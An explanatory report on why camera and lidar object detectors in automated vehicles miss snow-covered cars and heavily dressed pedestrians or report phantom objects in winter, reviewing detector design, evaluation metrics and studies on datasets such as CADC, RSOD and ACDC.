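# Why perception systems miss or invent objects in winter: snow-covered vehicles, heavily dressed pedestrians and out-of-distribution detection

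## How does a detector work, and what changes in winter?

The perception system of an automated vehicle uses sensor data to list the objects around the car, with the position and class of each. Much of this work is done by an object detector, a neural network that takes a camera image or a scan from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points) and returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Researchers train detectors on large collections of images in which people have marked the correct boxes, and most of those images show clear weather. In winter, a detector trained this way can miss a real object, such as a parked car under snow or a person in a thick coat. It can also report an object that isn't there, which is called a phantom detection or, in some papers, a hallucination. Both errors arise from ordinary weather and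 clothing, without an attacker.

### From image to boxes

The detector receives a camera image as a grid of pixels. The first part of the network, the backbone, slides small learned filters across this grid to produce a feature map. This is a coarser grid in which each position holds a list of numbers summarising the patch of image around it. Training alone determines which features these numbers represent. They can include wheels, window outlines, paint colour or the dark strip beneath a car, if these helped to predict the correct boxes in the training images.

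The detector generates candidate boxes from the feature map. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-stage design that researchers still test. The network places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at each position of the feature map. There are typically about 2,400 positions, which gives about 21,600 candidates per image. For each candidate, the network computes a score for "object" against "background" and four numbers used to shift and stretch the box to fit. A few hundred of the best candidates go on to the second stage, which scores each of them for every class it was trained to detect and adjusts the box again.

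Many newer designs drop the separate proposal stage. The YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") predicts boxes and classes for the whole image in one pass. The first version divides the image into a grid, and the cell containing an object's centre must predict that object (Schoder, 2024, *First Qualitative Observations on Deep Learning Vision Model YOLO and DETR*). A current version, described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), can output 8,400 candidates per image, each with four box coordinates and one score per class.

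Nearly all of these candidates are useless, and the detector removes most of them by discarding every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Several overlapping boxes usually remain for a single car, so a further step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. The default version of YOLO26 skips this step because one branch of the network is trained to make a single prediction for each object. This version returns at most 300 boxes.

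Developers usually set the threshold at the value that gives the best accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025). If those images show summer streets, the threshold suits the scores that clean, well-lit cars receive. The network may then produce a candidate box over a snowy car but leave it out of the output because its score falls slightly below the threshold.

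### Known class or background

A conventional detector has a fixed list of classes, which for a driving dataset might be cars, trucks, buses, pedestrians and bicycles. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes most traditional detectors as closed-set, meaning that they recognise only the classes they were trained on. They therefore treat every region of the image as either one of those classes or background. Some designs have an explicit background class. Others give each class its own score between 0 and 1 and treat a region as background if no score exceeds the threshold. Neither design has an output for an object that is clearly present but hard to identify.

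When an object belongs to none of the known classes, the detector either reports it as one of them or ignores it, according to Montoya and colleagues. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) points out that the wrong label can come with a high score. Training on background examples helps only to a point, since nobody can collect examples of everything a detector should not report.

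A car under snow differs slightly in that "car" is on the list. But the network classifies a region only by its features. If these no longer resemble those of the cars in training, the class scores drop and the detector treats the region as background. If a heap of snow happens to produce car-like features, the score for "car" rises and the detector reports one. Open-vocabulary detectors accept class names as text at the time of use, which lengthens the list of things a system can report. Jocher and colleagues offer such an extension of YOLO26. A longer list may not help much with objects that were already on it, such as cars.

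### Counting the errors

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-marked ones. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard rule that a reported box is a true positive if its IoU with a real object's box exceeds a set limit, typically 0.5, and a false positive otherwise. A real object with no matching box is a false negative, or miss.

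Suppose a parked car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and snow covers all but the bottom 20 pixels. If a detector draws its box around only the clear strip, the two boxes share 2,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together. The IoU is 0.4, below the usual threshold, so the benchmark records both a miss and a false positive, even though the detector responded to the car. For this reason, Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, split false positives into localisation errors, where the box fits a real object poorly, and background errors, where there is no object. Only background errors count as phantom detections here.

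Two ratios summarise the counts:

- precision = true positives / all reported boxes
- recall = true positives / all real objects

Suppose ten cars stand along a snowy street, and the detector reports eight boxes, six on real cars and two on heaps of snow. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident. Each row gives the precision and recall for all the boxes down to that row.

| Confidence | What is there | Precision | Recall |
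|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car | 100% | 10% |
| 0.90 | car | 100% | 20% |
| 0.84 | car | 100% | 30% |
| 0.76 | car | 100% | 40% |
| 0.63 | heap of snow | 80% | 40% |
| 0.55 | car | 83% | 50% |
| 0.41 | car | 86% | 60% |
| 0.34 | heap of snow | 75% | 60% |

With the confidence threshold at 0.3, the detector keeps all eight boxes. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes both phantoms but also two real cars. The four remaining boxes are all correct, so precision rises to 100% while recall falls to 40%. Lowering the threshold below 0.3 might recover some of the four cars missing from the table, if the network produced weak candidates for them, but it would probably add more phantoms too.

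Precision and recall change with the threshold, so researchers plot precision against recall over all thresholds. The area under the curve is the average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 100. In the example, AP is about 57, and it could not have passed 60 because the detector never found four of the ten cars. Mean average precision is the average of AP over all classes.

AP is convenient for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to performance on any one drive. A vehicle runs its detector at one confidence threshold, where a detector with a given AP may miss many objects or invent many. Studies also differ in how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct. On the COCO benchmark, a large set of everyday photographs, AP is averaged over overlap (IoU) limits from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter than using 0.5 alone. A drop in AP within one study is therefore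 more informative than a difference between two studies.

### Five things that change in winter

"Snow" covers several physical changes, and experiments often measure them together.

Falling snow between the sensor and the scene hides small parts of objects in a camera image and creates stray points in lidar data. Snow that has accumulated on a vehicle covers its paint, windows and lights and rounds off its outline, even when the air is clear. Researchers can measure this accumulation with a snow coverage rate, which is the area of snow inside an object's bounding box divided by the area of the box.

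Snow on the ground turns the background white, buries lane markings and kerbs, and removes much of the contrast between objects and their surroundings. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, notes this loss of contrast for trees, snow-covered parked cars and pedestrians. Snow or ice on the sensor blurs or blocks part of every image, whatever the scene contains. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) mentions a collection of driving videos that includes iced glass and dirty windscreens. Winter clothing such as hoods, scarves and long padded coats also changes a pedestrian's outline, whether or not it is snowing.

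Scale AI ranks falling snow as the most serious of the problems it lists, but gives no measurements. Yang and Bos give a good reason to study the changes separately. Simulations of snow for lidar mostly model the flakes in the air and leave out the snow on surfaces, and a study that sorts its data only by severity of snowfall can attribute an effect to the weather when it comes from the objects in the scene. This report deals mainly with accumulated snow on vehicles, the white background and winter clothing. It discusses falling snow and blocked sensors where experiments fail to separate them from these. Researchers have measured the effect of accumulated snow on vehicles fairly well, but have hardly measured the effect of winter clothing.

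### Distribution shift

All five changes are cases of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Most winter changes are covariate shift, in which a known class looks different, as when snow covers the top of a car. In semantic shift, a class appears that was absent from training, such as a snowmobile. Out-of-distribution detection methods, which score how much an input differs from the training data, have to handle both.

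Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues made an early measurement with cameras in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos, and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather. Average precision (AP) was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow, which is about 15% lower than in clear weather. In a separate test, the AP of a detector trained on daytime images fell further, from 30.0 by day to 21.5 by night. The loss in snow is probably larger in a real winter, because the weather in BDD100K is, according to the paper, often rather benign, with "rainy" images that show no more than a wet road.

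Artificial damage to the images did far more harm. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the same type of detector's score dropped from 36.4 to 12.2. The lower score is an average across fifteen kinds of damage, including blur, noise and compression, and only one of the fifteen is snow.

A detector can score much lower when its training and test data come from different collections. In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) trained a lidar detector on clear-weather scans from KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset, and tested it on cars in real snow in Canada. It scored 6.8 AP. The same network scored 47.9 after training on Canadian snow scans, and 32.6 after training on an equal mix of the two. The 41-point gap reflects all the differences between the two datasets, including snow. Yang and Bos document that the KITTI lidar has 64 laser channels and the Canadian one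 has 32, and that the labelled cars in the Canadian data are longer and wider. The streets also differ.

### Why winter data is scarce, and the Canadian dataset

The obvious remedy is to train on winter images, but there have never been many. KITTI was recorded only in clear weather. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reports no snow sequences in nuScenes, Argoverse or the Waymo Open Dataset, three of the large driving collections of the time. The Oxford RobotCar dataset had a single drive in snow and no object labels. Collections that include winter images may have fewer than their weather tags suggest. *SnowyLane* (2025), a study of lane detection, reports that BDD100K and similar sets contain only a few images with falling snow and none of snow-covered roads.

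Winter data is scarce partly for practical reasons. Anand and colleagues say that collecting real data across sensors and weather conditions is expensive and slow, and Yang and Bos add that snow varies greatly in space and time and that controlled test sites for it are lacking. A team has to be in the right place on the right day with a fully equipped car, and then pay people to label objects that are hard to see. In October 2026, Yang and Bos still described research on lidar in snowfall as comparatively limited.

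The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions (CADC) dataset was an attempt to fill the gap. Teams at the universities of Waterloo and Toronto fitted a Lincoln MKZ, which they named Autonomoose, with eight cameras covering the full circle and a 32-beam lidar. They recorded on three days in March 2018 and February 2019 in the Waterloo region of Ontario. The release contains 75 driving sequences over about 20 km. Scale AI labelled 7,000 lidar scans with 3D boxes, and 56,000 camera images accompany them. Snow covers the road in 57 of the sequences, while the other 18 have bare road. Each sequence also carries a snowfall level, from light to extreme, which the makers estimated by running a snow-removal filter on the lidar points close to the car and counting how many it took out. (The universities' press announcements give 33 km in place of 20; the figures here follow the paper.)

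Steven Waslander, one of the makers, says in an announcement by U of T Engineering, the Toronto faculty, that the existing training sets come from sunny summer days, and that algorithms trained on them can misclassify pedestrians and vehicles in adverse conditions "or even miss them entirely". Krzysztof Czarnecki, who led the Waterloo team, says much the same to Caldwell in *Teaching self-driving cars how to handle the worst of winter*: a self-driving car "might miss a vehicle, might miss a pedestrian". These are informed judgements by people who build such systems, but neither man gives an error rate or mentions phantom detections, and the paper contains no detector experiments.

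CADC is a promising place to look for vehicles under snow because it has about 282,000 car labels, with each car counted once per scan, and more than two thirds of them are for parked cars. However, the labels record only whether a car is parked, stopped or moving, not how much snow is on it. The roughly 63,000 pedestrian labels record only whether the person is an adult or a child, so the dataset cannot by itself show whether a heavy coat makes a person harder to detect. The original release also lacks matching drives in clear weather, which a later extension, CADC+, supplies for paired lidar experiments.

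## Why does a camera system miss a car covered in snow?

Accumulated snow hides or alters most of what a camera detector uses to recognise a car, including its outline, paint, windows and lights, and white ground removes the contrast between the car and its surroundings. Martynova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) saw both effects in *Revising deep learning methods in parking lot occupancy detection*, when they tested programs that judge whether a parking space is occupied. In pictures of snowy courtyards, the snow broke up the cars' appearance and made them blend into their surroundings. Recognition got worse as the snow got heavier, although the researchers give no figure for this.

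### Which features matter most

People can often recognise a car from a wheel alone, according to *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* (2017). *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) describes a program that works similarly on partly hidden vehicles. It detects parts such as tail lights and the number plate, then uses their positions to identify the whole object. An ordinary detector has no separate step for detecting parts, but its features can still depend on them. Snow collects on the roof, bonnet and windows, and may leave little visible except the wheels and the lower half of the doors.

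Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much image classifiers depend on an object's parts, its overall outline and its surface texture. They removed one of these at a time from 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories. Cutting a picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys most parts, such as a wheel or a window. Shuffling a coarser 3 × 3 grid breaks up the outline but leaves many parts whole, and a smoothing filter removes texture. ResNet50, a widely used older network, kept 83% of its accuracy without the outline and 80% without texture, but only 28% without the parts. People kept 76% of theirs without the parts.

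If detectors behave similarly, snow does more harm by covering the windows and lights than by changing the surface of the paint. The dependence on parts varies with training, however, since the same network kept 62% after a more modern training procedure. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about snow, because it included no snowy pictures and the networks only had to name the object in a picture, not find it.

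Snow can lower a detector's confidence in a box by hiding features that count towards "car". In many designs, the last layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum x into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In a much simplified example, the sum for "car" starts at a fixed value of −2.5, the windows and lights add 2.5, and the wheels and outline add 2. The total is 2, which gives a score of 0.88. If snow hides the windows and lights, the total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. If the snow also blurs the outline and takes away another 0.5, the score falls to 0.27. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 then drops the box, even though the wheels are in plain view.

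This reasoning applies to cameras. In lidar data, snow on a car can add points to it and may even make the car easier to detect, as Yang and Bos suggest.

### Grading images by snow cover

The most direct evidence that more snow means lower scores comes from *CF-YOLO* by Ding, Li and colleagues (2022). They collected 2,100 photographs of real snowy scenes, mostly streets and towns, in a dataset called RSOD (real-world snowy object detection), and labelled 3,159 pedestrians, 2,606 cars, 443 traffic lights and some other objects.

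The researchers graded the pictures by estimating the snow coverage rate of the objects. Marking every patch of snow by hand would have been impractical, so they trained a small network to find snow without labels. The training set was a few dozen pictures almost filled with snow, and the target for every output pixel was 1. A network can meet that target by returning 1 for any input. To prevent this, the researchers designed their own activation function, the rule that a network applies to each number it computes. It returns x² for inputs from 0 to 1, (x − 2)² for inputs from 1 to 2, and values of zero or less for everything else, so only inputs close to 1 give outputs close to 1.

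The network turns each picture into 32 output maps, and training uses the highest value among them at each pixel. A penalty on large weights keeps most weights close to zero. In the trained network, one map responded almost only to snow and another to edges. The researchers converted the snow map to black and white, counted the white pixels inside an object's box and divided that count by the box's area. This ratio ranges from 0.07 to 0.75 in their examples.

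They then sorted the pictures into four levels of difficulty and tested several detectors trained only on COCO. Two of these are versions of CF-YOLO, their own modification of the small detector YOLOv5s. The table gives each detector's AP at each level.

| Detector | Easy (600 images) | Normal (1,000) | Difficult (400) | Particularly difficult (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 41.1 | 36.1 | 26.4 | 25.2 |
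| SSD300 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 16.8 | 20.5 |
| EfficientDet D0 | 20.1 | 22.9 | 17.1 | 29.1 |
| EfficientDet D1 | 22.4 | 26.6 | 18.7 | 26.6 |
| CF-YOLO, smaller | 45.6 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 30.7 |
| CF-YOLO, larger | 63.8 | 35.5 | 26.3 | 31.9 |

YOLOv5s loses 39% of its score between the easy images and the hardest ones. But five of the six detectors do better on the hardest level than on the level below it, and both EfficientDet models do better there than on the easy images. The hardest level has only 100 images, so a small number of objects can move its scores by several points. The drop from "normal" to "difficult" is more reliable because it appears in all six detectors and is based on 1,400 images. It ranges from 21% to 38%.

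The grading is fairly rough. Ding and colleagues combined the snow coverage rate with their own visual judgement and give no cut-off values for the levels. They checked the rate only by eye, not against snow marked by hand. Because the box is a rectangle, the rate also includes any snow on the ground behind the car.

AP here is an average over all the labelled classes, so the scores also do not isolate cars. They do not measure how much accuracy drops in snow compared with clear weather either. YOLOv5s scores higher on the easy snow images (41.1) than on COCO's own validation images (36.3), so the two sets evidently differ in more than snow, and only comparisons within RSOD are informative.

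### Boxes below the threshold

Ding and colleagues noticed that YOLOv5s often missed large objects in snowy pictures, which is surprising because detectors usually do best on large objects. When they lowered the confidence threshold to 0.01, boxes appeared over these objects. The network had been producing the boxes, but their confidence scores were too low for them to reach the output.

This kind of miss happens in the final filtering, so a lower threshold in snow could in principle recover the car. A threshold of 0.01 would be far too low for driving, because it would also let through many empty boxes. The researchers show one example and say there are many like it, but they do not count how many missed objects reappear or how many false boxes come with them.

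They attribute the low scores to how information passes through the network. YOLOv5s predicts small objects from early, fine-grained feature maps and large objects from the last, coarsest one. Each position in that last map summarises a wide area of the picture. If snow has hidden the detail in much of that area, the later layers take in a growing share of meaningless values, which dilute the useful signal from a wheel or a window. Large cars would be affected most, because their features pass through the most layers.

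CF-YOLO is a partial test of this idea. It merges feature maps from several depths in one step, so the layer that detects large objects receives early features directly. On the hardest images, its two versions score 30.7 and 31.9, against 25.2 for the unmodified YOLOv5s. Over all 2,100 images, they score 34.5 and 32.7, against 34.3 for YOLOv5s. Ding and colleagues report no separate score for large objects, where dilution should matter most. Their account is plausible but weakly supported, and hidden windows and lights would lower a car's score even without dilution.

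### Does training on snow help?

Ding and colleagues also trained the detectors on 1,701 of the RSOD images for 20 epochs, or passes through the training images. On the 210 test images, YOLOv5s rose from 32.7 to 37.9 AP, and the other detectors gained between 6.8 and 12.3 points. These gains from short training on a modest number of snowy pictures suggest that snow-covered objects keep enough visible information for a detector to use.

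Some of the gain may have little to do with snow. A detector trained on RSOD also learns what the dataset's streets look like and how its makers drew the bounding boxes. Separating these effects would require a comparison detector trained on similar pictures without snow, which Ding and colleagues did not train.

In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) used ACDC, a set of Swiss driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness with matching views in clear conditions. They trained each copy of one detector on the clear images plus those from a single adverse condition, then tested every copy in snow. The copy trained with snow images scored 44.5 AP, only 3.5 points more than the copy trained with rain images, which scored 41.0. The fog and night copies scored 39.8 and 37.4.

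Martynova and colleagues found a much larger gain in their car parks. MobileNet, a small network, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.69 on the courtyard pictures after training on several merged parking datasets, and 0.97 after training on the courtyard pictures alone. But those pictures come from only five parking areas, and 42% were taken at night, so the network may have adapted to the places and the lighting as much as to the snow.

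### Cars seen from drones and traffic cameras

In images taken from above the road, a snow-covered roof can be most of the visible part of a car. For *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023) filmed 22 videos from a drone in northern Sweden, at heights of 120 to 250 metres, and labelled 26,313 cars in 8,450 frames. Snow depth ranges from none in one video to 10–15 cm in two others.

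Even detectors trained on this footage missed most of the cars. YOLOv5s had a recall of 33.7% and an AP50 (average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5) of 47.3. The newer YOLOv8s had a recall of 22.4% and an AP50 of 45.1. Augmentation, which here meant training on copies of the images with changed colours and rotations of up to 45 degrees, raised recall to 48.2% for YOLOv5s and 34.6% for YOLOv8s, and AP50 to 56.0 and 50.7.

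The stricter AP used on COCO, however, fell from 30.5 to 24.1 for YOLOv5s and from 29.8 to 24.1 for YOLOv8s. The detectors found more cars but drew looser boxes around them. The rotations may have caused this, because an upright box around a tilted label is larger than the car inside it.

It is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from snow. The researchers do not break their results down by snow depth, and doing so would not separate the effect of snow from the effect of a car's size in the picture. They filmed every video with more than 1 cm of snow from 250 metres and every video with less from 200 metres or lower, so cars under deeper snow also appear smaller. At 250 metres, one pixel covers 11 to 22 cm in most of the videos, so a car 4.5 metres long spans about 20 to 40 pixels.

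Their comparison with other drone datasets has a similar problem. Faster R-CNN scores 24.4 AP on the Swedish videos and 75.3 on a collection filmed on the Stanford campus, but only 27.3 on UAVDT, which includes no extreme weather.

Snow-covered vehicles blend into white backgrounds, as Huynh, Tran and colleagues observe in *TSBOW* (2026). The TSBOW dataset contains 198 videos from fixed traffic cameras in Suwon, South Korea, covering a full year of weather, with 48,061 hand-labelled frames. YOLOv12x, a large YOLO model they trained on these videos, had an AP50 of 72.3 in snow and 72.6 in normal weather. In a separate group of ten "disaster" videos, nine of them in extreme snow, its AP50 dropped to 65.6, and its recall was 55.9%, compared with 66.2% over the whole test set.

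Snow on vehicles may still make them harder to detect, despite the near-tie between snow and normal weather. A video counts as "snow" only if flakes are visibly falling, and one with snow left on the ground under a clear sky counts as "normal". The normal group may therefore include some snow-covered cars. Vehicles also overlap more often in the normal videos, which makes them harder to detect.

The test was also fairly easy because Huynh and colleagues trained the detector on the last three minutes of each video and tested it on the first five, so it had already learned from the same street in the same weather. That makes the drop in performance on the disaster videos more telling, but those videos combine snow on vehicles with thick snowfall and poor image quality.

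### Detectors trained only on clear days

A vehicle may be driven in snow for the first time with a detector trained only on images taken in good weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) reproduced this situation. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on 3,563 other clear images from the same dataset and, without any adjustment, on ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night. The detectors were three YOLO models, the two-stage Faster R-CNN, and DETR, which uses a transformer to relate every part of an image to every other part.

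AP50, averaged over four classes, was 16% to 24% lower in snow than in clear weather. At night the loss was 50% to 63%. The table shows the range across the five detectors for each class, with rain for comparison.

| Class | Objects in the snow images | Loss in snow | Loss in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,371 | 0–0.5% | 6–15% |
| Person | 778 | 1–11% | 21–27% |
| Truck | 173 | 24–40% | 2–39% |
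| Bus | 68 | 45–66% | 51–68% |

The detectors' scores on cars drop by almost nothing in snow. Four of the five score slightly higher than in clear weather, which the study's formula counts as zero loss. Each class has equal weight in the average, so 68 buses count as much as 2,371 cars. For YOLO11m, the strongest detector in clear weather, buses and trucks account for about nine tenths of the total loss. The detectors also do as badly on buses in rain as in snow, so snow on the roofs is unlikely to be the main reason for the loss on buses.

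The result for cars seems to conflict with the RSOD study because the two measure different things. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) counted a scene as snowy if snow was falling or lying on the ground, even if there was none on the vehicles. A car in traffic may carry little snow, and an ordinary car on a snowy road still shows its windows, lights and wheels. The result also fits Schoder's impression that ready-made detectors were relatively good at detecting cars in winter scenes on Austrian roads.

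Mahin and colleagues also took their clear images from BDD100K and their snowy images from ACDC, which could hide a real loss in accuracy. Shapiro and colleagues found that objects in ACDC's clear images are smaller on average, and often of harder classes, than those in its bad-weather images. One of their detectors scored 47.0 AP in snow and 32.3 in clear weather. If the cars in the snowy images are unusually large and easy to detect, they could offset some of the harm done by the weather. Mahin and colleagues could have checked this with ACDC's clear images.

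No detector was best on every measure. Faster R-CNN had the smallest overall loss in snow, at 16%, but its AP50 in snow was lower than YOLO11m's, at about 47 against 52. Faster R-CNN found 84% of the cars in snow, compared with 77% for YOLO11m, but only 28% of its car boxes were correct, compared with 82% of YOLO11m's.

DETR did worst, with an AP50 of only 28.0 in clear weather and a loss of 24% in snow. But *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (Mokayed, Saini and colleagues, 2024) reports that it did best on the Swedish drone videos, with an AP50 of 74.8 compared with 53.2 for YOLOv5s. Faster R-CNN reached only 10.2 in that study. The same research group had obtained 46.2 from it on the same dataset a year earlier, so differences in training can evidently affect the results more than differences in design.

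Mahin and colleagues also tested calibration, which is how closely a detector's confidence matches how often it is right. They grouped the boxes by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that were correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each group, is the expected calibration error. For the YOLO models, this error was below 0.02 in snow, slightly lower than in clear weather. From clear weather to snow, it rose from 0.20 to 0.24 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.54 for DETR.

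A detector can have a low calibration error and still miss snow-covered cars. The error is calculated only from the boxes the detector returns, so a car without a box does not affect it. Correct boxes can also be discarded even when their scores are well calibrated. If one in five boxes with a score of 0.2 contains a car, that score is accurate, but a threshold of 0.3 removes all of those boxes.

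## Why does a camera system report objects that are not there in a snowy scene?

A detector reports an object that is not there when something in the scene or on the lens produces enough of the features it has learned to associate with a class of object. In winter, heaps of snow, snow-covered houses and ice in front of the camera can cause this. There is much less evidence from real roads for these false detections than for missed cars, and most of it comes from one small study in Austria.

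### Phantoms on Austrian winter roads

Schoder took pictures with a smartphone every few seconds while driving through wintry Austria, and ran 14 ready-made models on them. Twelve were versions of YOLO, and two were different sizes of RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector built for real-time use. None had extra training on winter scenes.

The models reported trains, a ship, benches, chairs, umbrellas and a kite, none of which was there. They labelled a snowy house as a truck and sometimes labelled ice in front of the camera as a bird or a person. They also reported non-existent cars, pedestrians, bicycles and traffic lights. These errors are more troublesome than a false report of a ship, because such objects are plausible on a road and a vehicle cannot ignore them.

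Models with more parameters tended to find more of the real objects but also to report more that were not there. Larger models may be worse at telling snow from objects, or they may just give higher scores to everything, so that more boxes, both correct and false, pass the threshold. Comparing precision at equal recall would distinguish between these explanations, but Schoder judged the results by eye and did not count errors.

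The study does not give a phantom rate. It covers few scenes, and its list of phantoms combines the output of all 14 models, so any one model may have produced only some of them. It also does not isolate the effect of snow. Schoder ran the same models on pictures from California, where the largest YOLOv5 model reported a person who was not there and an RT-DETR model wrongly reported a bicycle. Phantoms seemed far more common in the Austrian pictures, but the camera and the roads also differed.

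### Snow shapes and the missing "unknown" answer

A heap of snow at the kerb can have the rounded outline of a parked car and a dark strip of shadow along its base. In the earlier simplified scoring example, a car with snow over its windows and lights still scores 0.38 from its outline and wheels. If the heap's outline and shadow add as much to the score as the car's outline and wheels, the heap also scores 0.38 and passes a threshold of 0.3.

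Training normally keeps the network's object scores low for background. Any part of a training image without a labelled object counts as background, and training adjusts the network's weights when it scores such a part too highly. But if the images contain hardly any snowbanks, training does little to correct a high score for one.

The house mislabelled as a truck shows the effect of a fixed list of classes. The false detections match the 80 classes of COCO, the usual training set for ready-made YOLO models, which includes trucks, kites and umbrellas but not houses. A detector trained on these classes should draw no box around a house. But if snow hides the roof tiles and the garden and leaves a large pale block with windows, "truck" may be the closest class available.

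A detector with an explicit background class, such as Faster R-CNN, can report an object that is not there even when the raw score for that object's class has not risen. The network gives a raw score to each class, including the background, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose the only classes are "background", with a raw score of 2, and "truck", with 0. The share for "truck" is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If an odd snowy surface lowers the background score to 0, the share for "truck" rises to 0.5.

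Open-vocabulary detectors, which have longer lists of classes, can still report objects that are not there. *SpurLens* (2025), a study of misleading visual cues, found that Grounding DINO, one such detector, tends to produce many wrong boxes with fairly high confidence. The test did not concern snow.

### Does a white background create phantoms?

Schoder thinks the unusual white background is the most likely cause of the Austrian phantoms, but a controlled experiment gives some reason to doubt that an unfamiliar background is enough to produce them. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) kept the objects in COCO photographs unchanged and replaced everything around them. They tested five detectors, including Faster R-CNN and YOLO26, at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The table shows how errors per image changed from the original photographs, as a range across the five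 detectors.

| New background | Change in misses | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of another place | +90% to +227% | −33% to −61% |
| Blurry random pattern | +11% to +67% | −44% to −63% |
| Smooth colour gradient | +6% to +51% | −26% to −52% |
| Single solid colour | −3% to +43% | −35% to −53% |

The detectors mostly missed more objects, and in every case they reported fewer false ones. A plain white expanse is probably closest to the solid colour, which cut false positives by at least a third.

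However, the experiment was not designed to provoke phantoms. A solid colour contains nothing that a detector could mistake for an object. The researchers also selected background photographs of other places without detectable objects, which probably excluded many scenes with misleading shapes. On a snowy street, the houses, bins and hedges are still there but look different. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that whiteness alone creates phantoms, but they do not show whether snow-covered clutter does.

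### Snow as a cue

Detectors also use an object's surroundings as evidence, since their deeper feature maps cover a wide area around it. This helps when the surroundings are typical, because a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat. According to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), it can also make a detector give a high score to a non-existent object in a scene where such objects usually appear, or miss a real object on a rare background.

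The best-known example of a model that used snow as a cue is a classifier of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained it on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

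Ribeiro and colleagues built this flaw into the classifier on purpose, to test whether people would notice it. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had led to the answer, only three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background.

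The experiment shows that a model can learn to recognize snow instead of the animal, and that this may go unnoticed when someone checks only a handful of mostly correct answers. It does not show how often this happens by accident in a large training set. The classifier also had to label a whole picture that contained an animal, whereas a detector that reports a phantom draws a box where there is no object.

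There is good evidence that context affects detectors, but it mainly concerns missed objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues also ranked 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs by how often their class occurs in that type of scene. Compared with the middle fifth, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth and 8% to 23% more in the most typical fifth, so familiar surroundings do not always help. The researchers suggest that detectors learn narrow ranges of lighting, size and position, and an object in a typical place can still fall outside them.

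Schoder's list offers a rough check on whether context produced the Austrian phantoms. If a white scene by itself raised the scores of objects that usually appear in it, the obvious phantoms would be skis and snowboards, which are both COCO classes. Schoder names neither, although the list is not complete. The kite, the ship and the umbrellas seem easier to explain by misleading shapes.

### Ice on the lens or windscreen

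Ice on the glass is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch with an irregular outline. Against a bright background it can look like a silhouette, which may be why some models reported a bird or a person. The patch also stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past. Tracking software, which links boxes from one frame to the next, could therefore treat it as an object moving ahead of the car at the same speed. This false detection would last longer than one caused by a heap of snow at the roadside.

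Manufacturers try to keep the glass clear. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automatic cleaning system with heating elements for its robotaxis' sensors. Drivers of ordinary cars often have to clear the sensors themselves. The inspection company DEKRA warns in *Electronic safety systems are no substitute for careful driving* (2026) that snow on the sensors may impair emergency braking and lane keeping.

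In cars already on the road, a blocked sensor may disable a function more often than it creates a phantom object. *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA* reports a March 2021 survey by Klingegård and Larsson of 1,002 users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Of these users, 45% had at some time been unable to use it because of dirty sensors, and 31% because of the weather. The researchers did not ask about phantom objects, and the dirt was not necessarily snow.

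### What a phantom does on the road

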